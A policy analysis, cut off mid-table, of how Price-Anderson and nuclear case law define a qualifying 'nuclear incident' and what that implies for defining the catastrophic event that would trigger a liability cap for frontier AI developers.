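# Defining the catastrophic incident that would trigger a liability cap for AI

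## Why a liability cap needs a defined incident

A liability cap is a legal limit on the total that liable parties must pay for one incident. The best-known example comes from nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act has since 1957 limited what the owners of American plants can owe the public after an accident. A few researchers and policy institutes now want something similar for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Any such law has to state which events the limit applies to. Nuclear law can define the event by a physical substance, because the injury has to result from the hazardous properties of nuclear material. AI has no equivalent substance, and a model may contribute to a cyberattack or a laboratory accident alongside people who misused it and companies that installed it carelessly. The harm may also take years to show. The definition determines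 which of the people harmed can claim under the special rules, and which have to share a limited sum.

### The parts of a nuclear-style regime

Congress had two aims in 1957, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Congress wanted money to be available to the public after an accident, and it wanted to remove the barrier that the prospect of very large claims posed to private companies. In the resulting bargain, victims get a surer route to payment and the industry gets a limit on what it can lose.

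Under strict liability, a claimant has to show that the accident caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. Price-Anderson comes close to this indirectly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, reactor owners must waive most of their legal defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the Act's term for an incident with a severe release of radioactivity. They keep those defenses after a smaller release.

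Channeling means directing all claims from an incident to one party, regardless of who else contributed. Reactor owners assume liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public, so a family living near the plant doesn't need to find out whether the operator, the builder or the maker of a faulty valve was at fault. Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that the liable party can pay, and the cap limits the total liability. The latest official amounts are in the NRC's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and match the Congressional Research Service's arithmetic.

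| Layer | Who pays | Amount available for one incident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million per reactor | about $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | about $0.75 billion |
| Total | | about $16.3 billion |

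The premiums are retrospective because owners pay nothing into the second layer until an accident has used up the first. The surcharge applies only if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers, and without it the total is $15.5 billion. Owners pay in installments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the pool fills at about $2.3 billion a year and a full assessment would take more than six years to collect. If claims exceeded the limit, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money, and the Act provides no source for it.

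Pro rata payment means paying every claimant the same fraction of their loss when the money does not cover all claims. Suppose one accident produces $40 billion in valid claims and the fund holds $16.3 billion. Each claimant would receive about 41 percent of their loss, so a household that lost a $300,000 home would get roughly $122,000. A real distribution might be less uniform, since a federal district court has to approve a plan of priorities once payments pass 15 percent of the funds. No court has had to ration the money yet. The accident with the most claims so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million, and no incident has gone beyond the first layer. The American record is therefore decent evidence that the first layer pays, but it reveals almost nothing about how the cap would work if claims exceeded the fund.

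*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes applying the whole arrangement to frontier AI and argues that its parts depend on each other. Without a cap, Trout argues, insurers would have to charge prohibitive premiums. Exclusive liability (Trout's term for channeling) reduces litigation and lowers insurers' total exposure. Because a bankrupt company cannot pay its full liability, a cap set well above a developer's own resources, combined with compulsory insurance, could leave victims better off than unlimited liability would. All of this assumes a clearly defined event. An insurer that sells $500 million of cover per event needs to know in advance what would count as an event and how many a bad year might contain.

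### Four jobs for a definition

A definition of the incident can determine when claimants may use the special regime, when ordinary lawsuits are barred, what unit the cap applies to, and who decides that an incident has happened. These functions conflict, and much of the difficulty with AI comes from using one phrase for all of them.

People who have been harmed will first want to know whether they can use the special rules, which offer a guaranteed fund and a lighter burden of proof, so they normally want a wide definition. That may matter more for AI than it did for reactors, because ordinary law might give them very little. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is difficult to establish when an AI agent acts without human direction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University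 of Houston, warned in the same article that an agent might do what would count as a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". If victims would otherwise have no claim, they give up nothing by accepting a capped one.

In exchange for access to the fund, claimants give up ordinary lawsuits. Channeling and the cap both fail if a claimant can collect from the fund and then sue the developer, or the developer's suppliers, for the remainder. The definition therefore also determines which suits the special regime replaces, so a wide definition is not always better for claimants. Someone with clear evidence of negligence by a rich company would rather fall outside the definition and sue for the full loss, while the company would rather have that person inside, sharing a fixed sum with everyone else. The same claimant might even want a broad reading on the day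 of the accident and a narrow one a year later, when the total of the claims has become clear.

The definition of an incident also affects which losses are insured. Because Price-Anderson covers nuclear accidents, all other American property and liability policies exclude them, as the NRC explains. This leaves no gap as long as the statute covers what the policies exclude, but for AI it might not. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that state commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, has filed wording that bars cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If Congress then created a special fund that opened only for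 catastrophes, a medium-sized loss could go uncovered because it was too closely connected with AI for an ordinary policy and too small for the fund.

The cap also needs a rule for counting incidents, because the $16.3 billion limit applies to each one. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Fukushima, where three reactors on one site released radioactivity in 2011 and media reports put the damage to the public at more than $90 billion. It calculates a limit of $47.8 billion for a similar accident in the United States, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of premiums from the whole industry. With $40 billion of claims against the fund, the household in the earlier example would then receive its full $300,000, instead of the $122,000 it would receive if the accident counted as one incident.

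Nuclear reactors are discrete units, but Congress still had to legislate how to count them. A plant made up of several small modular reactors can count as a single reactor when calculating the premiums owners owe after an accident, so the owners of six 120-megawatt units would owe up to $165.9 million rather than $995.6 million. AI has no obvious counterpart to the reactor or the site. CSIS notes that one failure in a widely deployed foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many companies build their own products) could cause losses to thousands of policyholders at once. A lawyer could describe that failure as one incident or as thousands, and the same cap would allow very different total liability in each case.

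Finally, someone has to declare that the incident has happened. Under Price-Anderson, the NRC makes the finding that removes the owners' defenses. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which provides federal money for insurers' losses after a major attack, the Treasury secretary certifies the event. CSIS wants any AI statute to define in advance a category of foundation model failure, a loss threshold and a certifying authority. It warns that litigation over the trigger would otherwise "consume the program's first decade".

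Its cautionary example is the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether an exclusion for acts of war covered the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. About $1.4 billion was at stake. An appeal court ruled in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024, the day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was to hear the case. The case is good evidence that a vague trigger is expensive, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because the disputed words came from private insurance policies and no official had the power to certify anything.

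American nuclear law relies heavily on the phrase "nuclear incident". The statute defines "public liability", which the fund pays for and the cap limits, as any legal liability arising from a "nuclear incident" or a precautionary evacuation. Arceneaux and colleagues distinguish three legal issues: the meaning of the phrase, the transfer of lawsuits to federal court, and the fate of state-law claims when a claimant has not proved that a nuclear incident took place. If the phrase determines both who can use the federal regime and who is barred from state court, a claimant who cannot prove a nuclear incident may be unable to recover under either. Drafters can avoid this by using separate phrases for separate purposes, as Congress once did when it made the waiver of defenses depend on an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

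Existing definitions of an AI incident are a poor fit for a liability cap because most were written for reporting or managing risk. Illinois, for example, passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. A definition used for reporting should err on the side of including too much, because an unnecessary report does little harm. CSIS recommends copying the American aviation reporting system, to which pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports of near misses every year. Near misses are very useful to safety engineers, but they leave few people with a loss to claim for. Reporting also works without a rule for deciding whether ten similar reports describe one event or ten.

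A draft bill from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would let the government block models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). These thresholds can be rough because they apply to a forecast of the harm a model might cause. If a legislature used them for a liability cap, lawyers would have to argue over whether the fifty-first person's injury was serious and whether it was part of the same incident as the other fifty, and everyone's compensation would depend on the answers.

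### Where AI liability caps stand at the end of 2026

No legislature appears to have enacted a nuclear-style cap for AI. Existing limits are mostly private. For example, OpenAI's standard business terms limit the company's liability to twelve months of the customer's fees, according to an Ada Lovelace Institute study that CSIS cites. Such a contract binds the customer but doesn't limit claims by strangers whom the system harms, and they are the people a nuclear-style regime is meant for. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would go further and shield developers from liability for certain very large harms.

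Trout proposes a cap most directly. Developers would carry compulsory insurance and face limited, strict and exclusive liability whenever a "Critical AI Occurrence" causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. CSIS calls on Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop modeled on Price-Anderson, and repeats rough figures from an insurance industry coalition. Private parties would bear about $500 million themselves, an industry pool in the low tens of billions would come next, and federal money would cover losses above both.

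A backstop supplies money once losses pass a certain point, whereas a cap limits what the defendants owe. A law could contain either without the other, but both need the same finding that a qualifying event has occurred. CSIS slightly overstates the Price-Anderson guarantee when it describes the federal government as standing behind the two industry layers. For today's large reactors, Congress is committed only to considering further relief for losses above those layers. CSIS would have Congress collect data on AI losses before setting the amounts.

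Most of the recent proposals in Washington would expand AI developers' liability rather than cap it, though none has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, released as a discussion draft on October 7, 2026, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*) and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a narrower bill on hacking that would impose criminal and civil liability on both developers and operators of AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be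 held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has written a model state bill that would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harms.

The Trump administration also opposes relieving developers of liability, though it prefers existing law to new statutes. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15 that AI creators should be "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). A week later, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) covered an interview in which Bessent refused AI companies a government "liability shield" and called the idea "bad business for the American people". Bessent was talking about removing the companies' liability entirely.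 It is unclear how far his objection extends to a scheme in which they would give up most of their defenses in exchange for a high cap on what they pay.

Relying on existing law leaves open who is liable in the first place. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents for deciding whether the developer of a rogue agent or the business that deployed it should pay, or how much care a developer has to take. While that remains so uncertain, developers have less to gain from a cap. A strict liability statute like the CLAIM Act would give developers and their insurers a much stronger reason to ask Congress for a cap in return.

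## How nuclear law defines a nuclear incident

A legislature that wanted to cap AI developers' liability would probably start from the wording Congress adopted for reactors. *Definitions*, a section of the Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. 2014), defines a nuclear incident in paragraph (q) as an occurrence in the United States that causes injury, illness or death, or damages property or prevents its use. The harm must result from the "radioactive, toxic, explosive, or other hazardous properties" of certain nuclear materials. The core of this wording dates from 1957, and courts still disagree about what happens to people whose losses fall just outside the definition.

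### The elements of the definition

The statute doesn't define "occurrence". Paragraph (q) doesn't require the event to be sudden or accidental, or anyone to be at fault.

The occurrence has to happen in the United States, but the harm can be anywhere, so a release in Michigan that sickened people in Ontario would count. For some purposes, the term also covers occurrences abroad. Congress widened that coverage for federal contractors in March 2024 by dropping a requirement that the nuclear material belong to the United States.

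The short list of harms omits emotional distress and increased risk of future illness. American Nuclear Insurers (2016), the pool of insurance companies that covers the country's commercial reactors, collected court decisions applying the list in a brief to the Supreme Court. Courts have refused to count contact with radiation that a person only finds offensive, DNA damage without symptoms, or the cost of medical monitoring. Someone whose exposure has raised their chance of cancer therefore has no qualifying injury until a disease appears.

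The materials fall into three groups. Source material is mainly uranium and thorium, including their ores. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. Byproduct material includes substances that become radioactive in a reactor and the waste left over from processing ore. Congress added certain radium sources and the products of particle accelerators to this group in 2005, and extended the wording to fusion machines in 2024. The NRC can also add materials to the first two groups. A court can still look up whether a material is covered at any given time.

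Finally, the harm has to come from a hazardous property of the material. Uranium is also a toxic metal, so a neighbor's kidney damage from uranium dust could qualify even if the radiation dose was trivial. Burns from clean steam at the same plant would not qualify, because the steam isn't a listed material.

Paragraph (q) sets no minimum loss. One neighbor's illness is enough for a nuclear incident, and the word "substantial" appears only in the separate definition of an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A multibillion-dollar cap makes no difference to a $50,000 claim, but the special regime affects small claims in other ways. The defendant can move the case to federal court. Since 1988, courts also cannot award punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish) against a defendant if the government has agreed to cover what that defendant owes for the incident.

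In return, nobody has to count casualties before knowing which law applies. If the definition required fifty deaths, the first lawsuits might be well under way before anyone knew whether the special regime covered them.

### Losses when nothing escapes

The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026) traces the evacuation clause in the definition of "public liability" to 1988, when Congress added liability arising from a "precautionary evacuation". Such an evacuation must take place near a nuclear facility or along a transport route. It must result from an event that is not itself a nuclear incident but poses an imminent danger of injury or property damage from the radiological properties of nuclear material. A state or local official with legal authority must initiate it after reasonably deciding that public health and safety require it.

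Suppose a cooling failure leads a governor to evacuate a town for five days, and engineers then regain control of the reactor without any release of radioactive material. A restaurant owner in the town has lost five days of income, and the evacuation clause brings that loss within the Act even though nothing harmful reached the restaurant. To be paid, the owner still needs a legal ground for recovering lost income, normally from state law. The Act also covers the state's reasonable additional costs of responding. A family that chose to leave the night before the order would have a much weaker case. Requiring an official's order separates covered losses from the general cost of public alarm, which could be very large and hard to verify.

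Many other countries follow the Paris Convention of 1960 or the Vienna Convention of 1963, but the United States belongs to neither. Both treaties, in their current versions, define a nuclear incident as any occurrence, or "series of occurrences having the same origin", that causes nuclear damage. The quoted phrase is a rule for combining occurrences into one incident, and paragraph (q) has no equivalent. If a reactor vented radioactive gas on three separate days because of one damaged fuel assembly, the releases would probably count as one incident under the treaties, but lawyers could argue for either one or three under the American wording.

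The treaties also treat near misses differently from American law. Since a 1997 revision, the Vienna definition has included an occurrence that creates a "grave and imminent threat" of nuclear damage, but only to cover the cost of preventive measures. The revised Paris Convention, in force since 2022, similarly counts the cost of reasonable measures against such a threat as nuclear damage. Neither treaty requires an evacuation before these costs can be compensated. A water company that closed its intake downstream of a failing reactor could therefore have a claim under the treaty wording, but the American clause would help only if the public had also been evacuated.

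The treaty approach seems to fit AI better. A hospital group that takes its systems offline to stop a runaway agent incurs costs before any intrusion and without any evacuation. But it would be harder to judge whether a threat is "grave and imminent" for software than for a reactor, whose temperature and pressure engineers can measure.

### Slow releases count too

Much of the litigation under nuclear law is about slow contamination rather than a single reactor accident, so the law is also relevant to harms that build up over years.

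People who lived near the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a uranium enrichment plant in Ohio, sued under state law over radioactive discharges that they alleged were still harming them, as Justia's *Matthews v. Centrus Energy Corp* (2021) summarizes. They argued that the Price-Anderson Act did not cover their claims, but the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, disagreed. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2021), the judges gave "occurrence" its ordinary meaning, roughly anything that happens, and held that "ongoing releases" could qualify. Because the residents had disclaimed reliance on the Act, the court upheld the dismissal of their whole suit. Three months later, the Eighth Circuit also relied on the plain meaning of "occurrence" in a case about nuclear waste in St. Louis, as the law firm Pillsbury reports.

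A nuclear incident can therefore extend over time. The law links the injuries by the material that caused them. But these courts were deciding only whether the Act applied, so they did not have to say how many incidents a decade of leaks contains. Applying a per-incident cap would require that count.

### Rocky Flats and the claims below the line

The Rocky Flats plant, 16 miles from downtown Denver, made nuclear weapon components for the federal government from the 1950s until 1989, when FBI agents raided it. Workers had mishandled radioactive waste for years. Some of it had leached into nearby water, and some had traveled through the air and settled in the soil. In 1990, property owners in a 30-square-mile area east of the plant sued its two operators, Dow Chemical and Rockwell, for trespass and nuisance.

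The case took fifteen years to reach a jury, which awarded about $177 million for lost property value and $200 million in punitive damages. Interest added another $549 million, for a total of about $926 million.

The owners' experts had testified that any exposure to plutonium raises the risk of cancer, but they called the increase small and couldn't quantify it. The trial judge had told jurors that "some increased risk" could be enough. The Tenth Circuit overturned the judgment in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation* (2010), in an opinion by Judge Michael Murphy. As Courthouse News Service reported, Murphy held that the trespass claim required actual physical damage to the properties, and that a health risk of unknown size could not establish loss of use. A fall in the price of a house next to a contaminated site was not by itself a nuclear incident.

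Dow and Rockwell had won, but the owners then used the ruling against them by no longer trying to prove a nuclear incident and asking for judgment on the jury's nuisance verdict under Colorado law alone. The companies replied that anyone who alleges a nuclear incident and fails to prove it can recover nothing. Neil Gorsuch, then a Tenth Circuit judge, sided with the owners in *Cook v. Rockwell International Corporation* (2015).

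Gorsuch found that the companies had raised their argument too late, and he also rejected it on the merits. Under the Act, a case goes to federal court once someone asserts a nuclear incident, and the cap and the government's indemnity apply once someone proves one. Gorsuch found no provision that cancels state-law claims when the proof fails. Because the statute defines an incident as an occurrence that causes certain harms, Congress must have expected "lesser" occurrences that do not cause them. Gorsuch reasoned that it would be strange to guarantee payment to victims of large accidents while barring claims over small ones. He also noted that $926 million was only 7.29 percent of the $12.7 billion cap then in force for federal contractors, so the claims hardly threatened the industry.

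The argument from the text is persuasive, but the argument from size is weaker, because paragraph (q) distinguishes an incident from a lesser occurrence by the kind of harm and sets no minimum loss. A single $500,000 cancer claim can be a nuclear incident, while $926 million in lost property value and penalties is not. American Nuclear Insurers made a similar complaint when it asked the Supreme Court to take the case. It argued that the ruling gave people with "economic stigma" claims advantages in court that cancer sufferers do not have. American Nuclear Insurers had an obvious financial interest, but cancer sufferers do have to sue under the federal regime, which limits damages, while a homeowner who can prove only a lower sale price may avoid those limits.

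Other appeals courts have rejected that result. In 2008, according to the same brief, the Ninth Circuit barred state-law claims over "subcellular damage" from radiation. In 2011 the Fifth Circuit refused to let plaintiffs who had failed to prove bodily injury sue instead for offensive contact under Texas law. The same exposure might therefore support a state-law claim in Denver but not in Houston. The Supreme Court never resolved the conflict in the Rocky Flats case, because the companies' petition was dismissed in May 2016, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Dow Chemical Company v. Cook* (2016). The question is not fully settled even in the Tenth Circuit, because Gorsuch dealt only with whether the Act expressly displaces state claims. The companies had not argued that it does so by implication.

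Congress could have prevented this dispute by adding one sentence about claims that fall short of a nuclear incident. An AI statute would need such a sentence even more, because any definition that sets a minimum number of deaths or dollars in damage would exclude many people with serious injuries.

### Coldwater Creek and the federal dose limits

During the Second World War the government hired Mallinckrodt Chemical Works to process uranium in St. Louis. The waste went to a site near the airport and later to another beside Coldwater Creek. Cotter Corporation bought the material at the second site in the late 1960s, dried part of it for shipment to Colorado, mixed the rest with soil and dumped it in a landfill. Two sisters, Nikki Steiner Mazzocchio and Angela Steiner Kraus, lived for many years in apartments that flooded with water from the creek. In 2018 doctors diagnosed both with multiple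 myeloma, a blood cancer, and in 2022 the sisters sued. These facts come from their complaint, which the courts must accept as true at this stage. No court has yet found that the waste caused the cancers.

Nobody in the appeal disputed that the sisters had alleged a nuclear incident, a term that Judge Morris Arnold (2024), writing for the Eighth Circuit in *Nikki Mazzocchio v. Cotter Corporation*, remarked the statute defines broadly. The parties disputed the standard of care, meaning how careful the defendants had to be. Cotter and its co-defendants argued that federal limits on radiation doses were the only standard, so a company that stayed within them was not liable. Arnold disagreed because the Act takes its rules of decision from state law unless they conflict with the Price-Anderson section itself, which contains nothing about dose limits. He added that the NRC has said that compliance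 with its rules is not a safe harbor from lawsuits.

Three other appeals courts have held that federal rules alone set the standard, and the Department of Justice agrees. It argues that state law should supply the general framework of a claim, such as the need to prove duty and breach, but that Congress never let states decide how much radiation is permissible. The Department still advised the Supreme Court to wait until the case was further along. The Court declined to hear the case on May 18, 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026), so the sisters' claims can proceed.

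The dispute matters for the definition because a nuclear incident brings a claimant into the regime but is not enough to establish liability. Where the federal limits are the sole standard, a person with a qualifying illness can be barred from using ordinary state law and still have no claim under the regime because the dose was too low. In *McGlone v. Centrus Energy Corp* (2022), the Southern District of Ohio recounts its earlier ruling that a complaint failed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that they or their properties had received radiation above the legal limits.

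### What makes the definition workable

The list of materials is the most useful part of the definition. A laboratory can test whether a garden contains plutonium, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's intentions or on how many companies were careless. The evidence can also last for decades. Cotter certified that its site by the creek was clean, and later surveys still found radioactive material there. However, proving that a substance is present is easier than proving that it did harm, as the Rocky Flats owners found.

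Radiation is also measurable, which is why regulators could write dose limits. Even in the Eighth Circuit, where the limits are not conclusive, both sides can argue about a specific number. AI developers have no comparable measure of how much exposure to a model is too much.

The definition of a nuclear incident does not require a licensed site, though a license helps identify who should carry insurance. According to Justia's *In Re: Cotter Corporation* (2022), the Eighth Circuit held in the earlier St. Louis case that federal courts can hear claims over any nuclear incident, even if the defendant had no applicable license or indemnity agreement. The license matters more in determining whom the cap and the indemnity protect.

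Cotter has separately sought indemnity from the federal government for its liability. In February 2025 the Federal Circuit held that indemnity was not confined to the company that had contracted with the government, because the Price-Anderson Act also covers "any other person who may be liable", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The United States' *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) criticizes this as a windfall of up to $16.6 billion per incident for private companies far removed from the original contract. AI would raise the same problem more often, since a model may pass through several businesses before it harms anyone.

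Insurance policies follow the same boundary. Ordinary policies contain nuclear exclusions, and the nuclear pool sells cover for "public liability" as the Act defines it. Congress reviewed and approved the pool's standard policy in 1957, and NRC regulations incorporate it, so the statute and the insurance contract developed together. The policies fit the statute least well for the claims that *Cook* allowed. American Nuclear Insurers warned that the decision could create uninsured liabilities, presumably because a contamination claim that isn't a nuclear incident might fall outside the nuclear policy while the nuclear exclusion in an ordinary policy still applied.

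## The stricter nuclear test and its use at Three Mile Island

A single neighbor's illness can count as a nuclear incident. An extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO), the stricter category that Congress added in 1966, requires the NRC to find both a substantial release of radioactivity and substantial damage to the public. NRC regulations set numerical thresholds for each. Three Mile Island, the most serious accident at an American commercial reactor, did not meet them.

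### What the finding changes

Congress worried that valid claims after a major accident could spend years in state courts, according to a background paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979). Some states might insist on proof of negligence. In others, the time limit for suing began to run before a person with a hidden injury could know about it. Replacing state law with a federal right to sue met considerable resistance, so the 1966 amendments relied on contracts in which reactor owners and their insurers would agree in advance to give up certain defenses. The insurers feared nuisance suits over minor releases, so Congress made the waivers apply only if there was an extraordinary nuclear occurrence (ENO).

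After an ENO, defendants cannot argue that they took reasonable care or that the claimant was partly to blame. They also cannot claim immunity as a charity or a public body, or rely on a state's filing deadline if the claimant sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Under the law in force in 1979, the restriction on using filing deadlines ended twenty years after the accident, unless state law allowed longer.

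Even after an ENO finding, the claimant has to prove the injury, its monetary cost and that the accident caused it. Suppose a dairy farmer near a damaged reactor throws away a week's contaminated milk. The farmer needs to prove only the loss of the milk, its price and the connection to the release, but without the finding may also need expert witnesses on valves and control-room training to show that the operator was careless. The waivers help much less when someone develops cancer ten years later, because the hardest thing to prove is usually that the radiation caused it, and defendants can still contest that.

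In 1979, a finding that an accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" also let all claimants sue in the same federal district court, but access to federal court no longer depends on that finding.

### The two criteria

The U.S. Code considers only releases and damage "offsite", so the cost of a wrecked reactor doesn't count. It leaves the meaning of "substantial" to written criteria and bars courts from reviewing the finding. The criteria, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrences*, still use the figures the NRC's predecessor adopted in 1968.

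Criterion I concerns the release and can be met in two ways. The first is a projected dose to someone offsite of more than 20 rem to the whole body or bone marrow, 30 rem to the thyroid or another organ, or 60 rem to the skin. A rem is a unit of radiation dose, and American nuclear workers may normally receive up to 5 in a year. The projected dose counts even if nobody received it, because the rule includes people who "could have been, or might be exposed". The second is contamination of at least 100 square meters of offsite property above set levels. The level for plutonium and similar elements is 0.35 microcuries per square meter, or 3.5 on adjoining land that the operator owns or leases.

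The Commission considers Criterion II, the damage test, only after finding a substantial release. Five deaths or hospitalizations offsite within 30 days would be enough if the victims show objective clinical evidence of injury from the nuclear material. Damage of $2.5 million to one person, or $5 million in total, would also be enough. Smaller losses can qualify if at least 50 people each lose $5,000 or more and the total reaches $1 million. Damage includes cleanup costs, lost use of property and losses from appropriate protective action, such as evacuating.

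American prices have risen roughly ninefold since 1968, so the $5 million threshold is now far easier to reach than its drafters intended. A dollar threshold in an AI statute would also become easier to reach over time unless the statute adjusted it for inflation.

Unlike the definition of a nuclear incident, Criterion I also has a rule for combining events. It refers to an event "comprised of one or more related happenings", so several connected releases can count together toward the thresholds.

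### Measuring the release

The accident on March 28, 1979, badly damaged the second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Radioactive material escaped at levels detectable offsite. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and many other people left on their own. In July the NRC opened an inquiry into whether the accident was an ENO. A staff panel held a public hearing in Harrisburg and reported at the end of the year, and the Commission issued its decision on April 16, 1980.

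The panel first set the end of the accident at May 9, when discharges from the plant had fallen back within normal regulatory limits (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Determination*, 1980). Any later release above those limits would count as a separate nuclear incident. Lawyers for local residents wanted the Commission to wait until no further releases were possible, but cleaning up the reactor could take several more years, and Congress had wanted a quick decision.

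Treating a later release as a separate incident would put its victims' claims under a separate cap. It would also presumably prevent radiation from that release from counting toward the first accident's thresholds. The panel could choose May 9 as the end of the accident because regulators had already defined normal discharges from a reactor. Nobody has defined a normal level of harmful output from an AI model, so an AI statute would need another way to decide when an incident ends, such as the date on which the developer withdraws the model.

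To test Criterion I, the panel wanted a dose estimate that was very unlikely to be too low. It imagined a person who was always where offsite radiation was highest during the accident. It also added a wide margin for measurement error and did not correct for dosimeters known to read too high. Based on the measurements, this person's whole-body dose was about 1.4 rem, or one-fourteenth of the threshold, and the skin dose was less than one-sixth of its threshold. A separate calculation, based on how much radioactivity had left the reactor, put the doses between 1/25 and 1/4 of the thresholds. The highest dose anyone actually received was probably about 0.075 rem, less than 1/250 of the whole-body threshold. Ground contamination was about one-sixth of its threshold on the least favorable calculation.

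The residents' lawyers argued that a child who stayed at the plant boundary and downwind for all 43 days could have reached the thyroid threshold. The test's wording, "could have been, or might be", left room for this argument, but the Commission refused to rest its decision on "total departures from realistically estimated exposures". Its reasoning is mostly sound, because a far-fetched scenario that goes over the threshold proves very little, while one that stays below it shows that nobody exceeded it. However, the panel's own imaginary person was just as far-fetched, and because the panel left out children, its estimate was not a true upper limit for the thyroid.

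The Commission also said it would treat the thresholds as a guide. A realistic estimate slightly below 20 rem might therefore have been enough, but no realistic estimate came close.

### Losses from evacuation and fear

Criterion II was much harder to apply. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) thought in July 1979 that evacuation losses might reach $5 million if counted in detail. Plaintiffs in Harrisburg also sought damages for mental suffering, lower property values and lost business. The Commission said that only extended litigation could establish those amounts, and it doubted that Congress had meant to include losses not caused by a substantial release. It described an explicit finding on Criterion II as "almost impossible to reach" and did not make one, since the accident had already failed to meet Criterion I.

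Later payments suggest that evacuation costs alone would have satisfied Criterion II. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Criteria for an Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (2000), most of the roughly $71 million that insurers paid resulted from the evacuation. Some of that money presumably covered claims handling, but the threshold was only $5 million.

The 1968 criteria were based on the expectation, still stated in the Code of Federal Regulations, that substantial damage is "extremely unlikely" without a release above the thresholds, because the thresholds are so low. At Three Mile Island, however, most of the physical damage was inside the plant, and most of the cost to the public came from people leaving. The Commission acknowledged that an even worse accident could force a widespread evacuation and still have only minor radiological consequences.

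People decide whether to evacuate before they know how large a release will be, while Criterion I depends on what instruments eventually measure. A family that left on the governor's advice acted sensibly even if the radiation turned out to be slight. The family's hotel bill resulted from the accident, but it could not count toward classifying the accident as an ENO.

There is a reasonable case for excluding such losses. Congress intended the waivers for accidents that would create an urgent need for large payments, and it seems to have had sudden, heavy releases in mind. At Three Mile Island, the insurers did not wait for any finding before they began paying families the governor had advised to leave, and by April 1980 they had settled most of the costs directly associated with the evacuation. The waivers would have mattered more to shopkeepers or homeowners whose claims the insurers disputed,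 and the Commission found the value of those claims hardest to estimate.

### What the negative finding left in place

The Commission conceded that the accident was extraordinary in the everyday sense. Its finding meant only that the defendants kept their defenses. The federal court in Harrisburg could apply ordinary state tort law to the pending cases, and claimants had the rights they would have had without the 1966 amendments.

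The accident was still a nuclear incident. The U.S. Code defines that term as any qualifying occurrence, "including an extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so ENOs are a subset of nuclear incidents. Insurers could pay claims under their nuclear policies whether or not the NRC found an ENO. The $560 million limit on liability also applied despite the negative finding. At the time of the accident, it comprised $140 million from private insurance, up to $335 million from reactor owners and $85 million from the government.

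Below the ENO threshold, defendants keep both the cap and their defenses. This matters little to victims when claims are far below the cap, as they were at Three Mile Island. But if a damaged reactor forced a large city to evacuate for a month but released almost no radiation, claims could exceed the cap while each claimant still had to prove negligence, if state law required it. A drafter who uses separate definitions for the cap and the waivers, as Congress did, should therefore check whether an event could be expensive enough to reach the cap without triggering the waivers. For AI, the simplest protection might be to waive the defenses automatically once claims approach the cap.

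### The attempt to rewrite the criteria

On July 24, 1979, two advocacy organizations, the Public Citizen Litigation Group and the Critical Mass Energy Project, petitioned the NRC on behalf of five people from Middletown, Pennsylvania. They asked the NRC to declare the accident an ENO and to revise its criteria whether or not it did so. The NRC rejected the first request in its 1980 decision but agreed that the criteria needed another look. Commissioner Gilinsky thought they reflected an "outdated and overly relaxed view" of acceptable radiation doses.

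In 1985 the NRC proposed three alternatives, which it later enclosed in a letter to Public Citizen (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2000). The alternatives use the rad, a unit of absorbed radiation about equal to a rem for gamma rays.

| Version | Test for a substantial release | Test for substantial damage |
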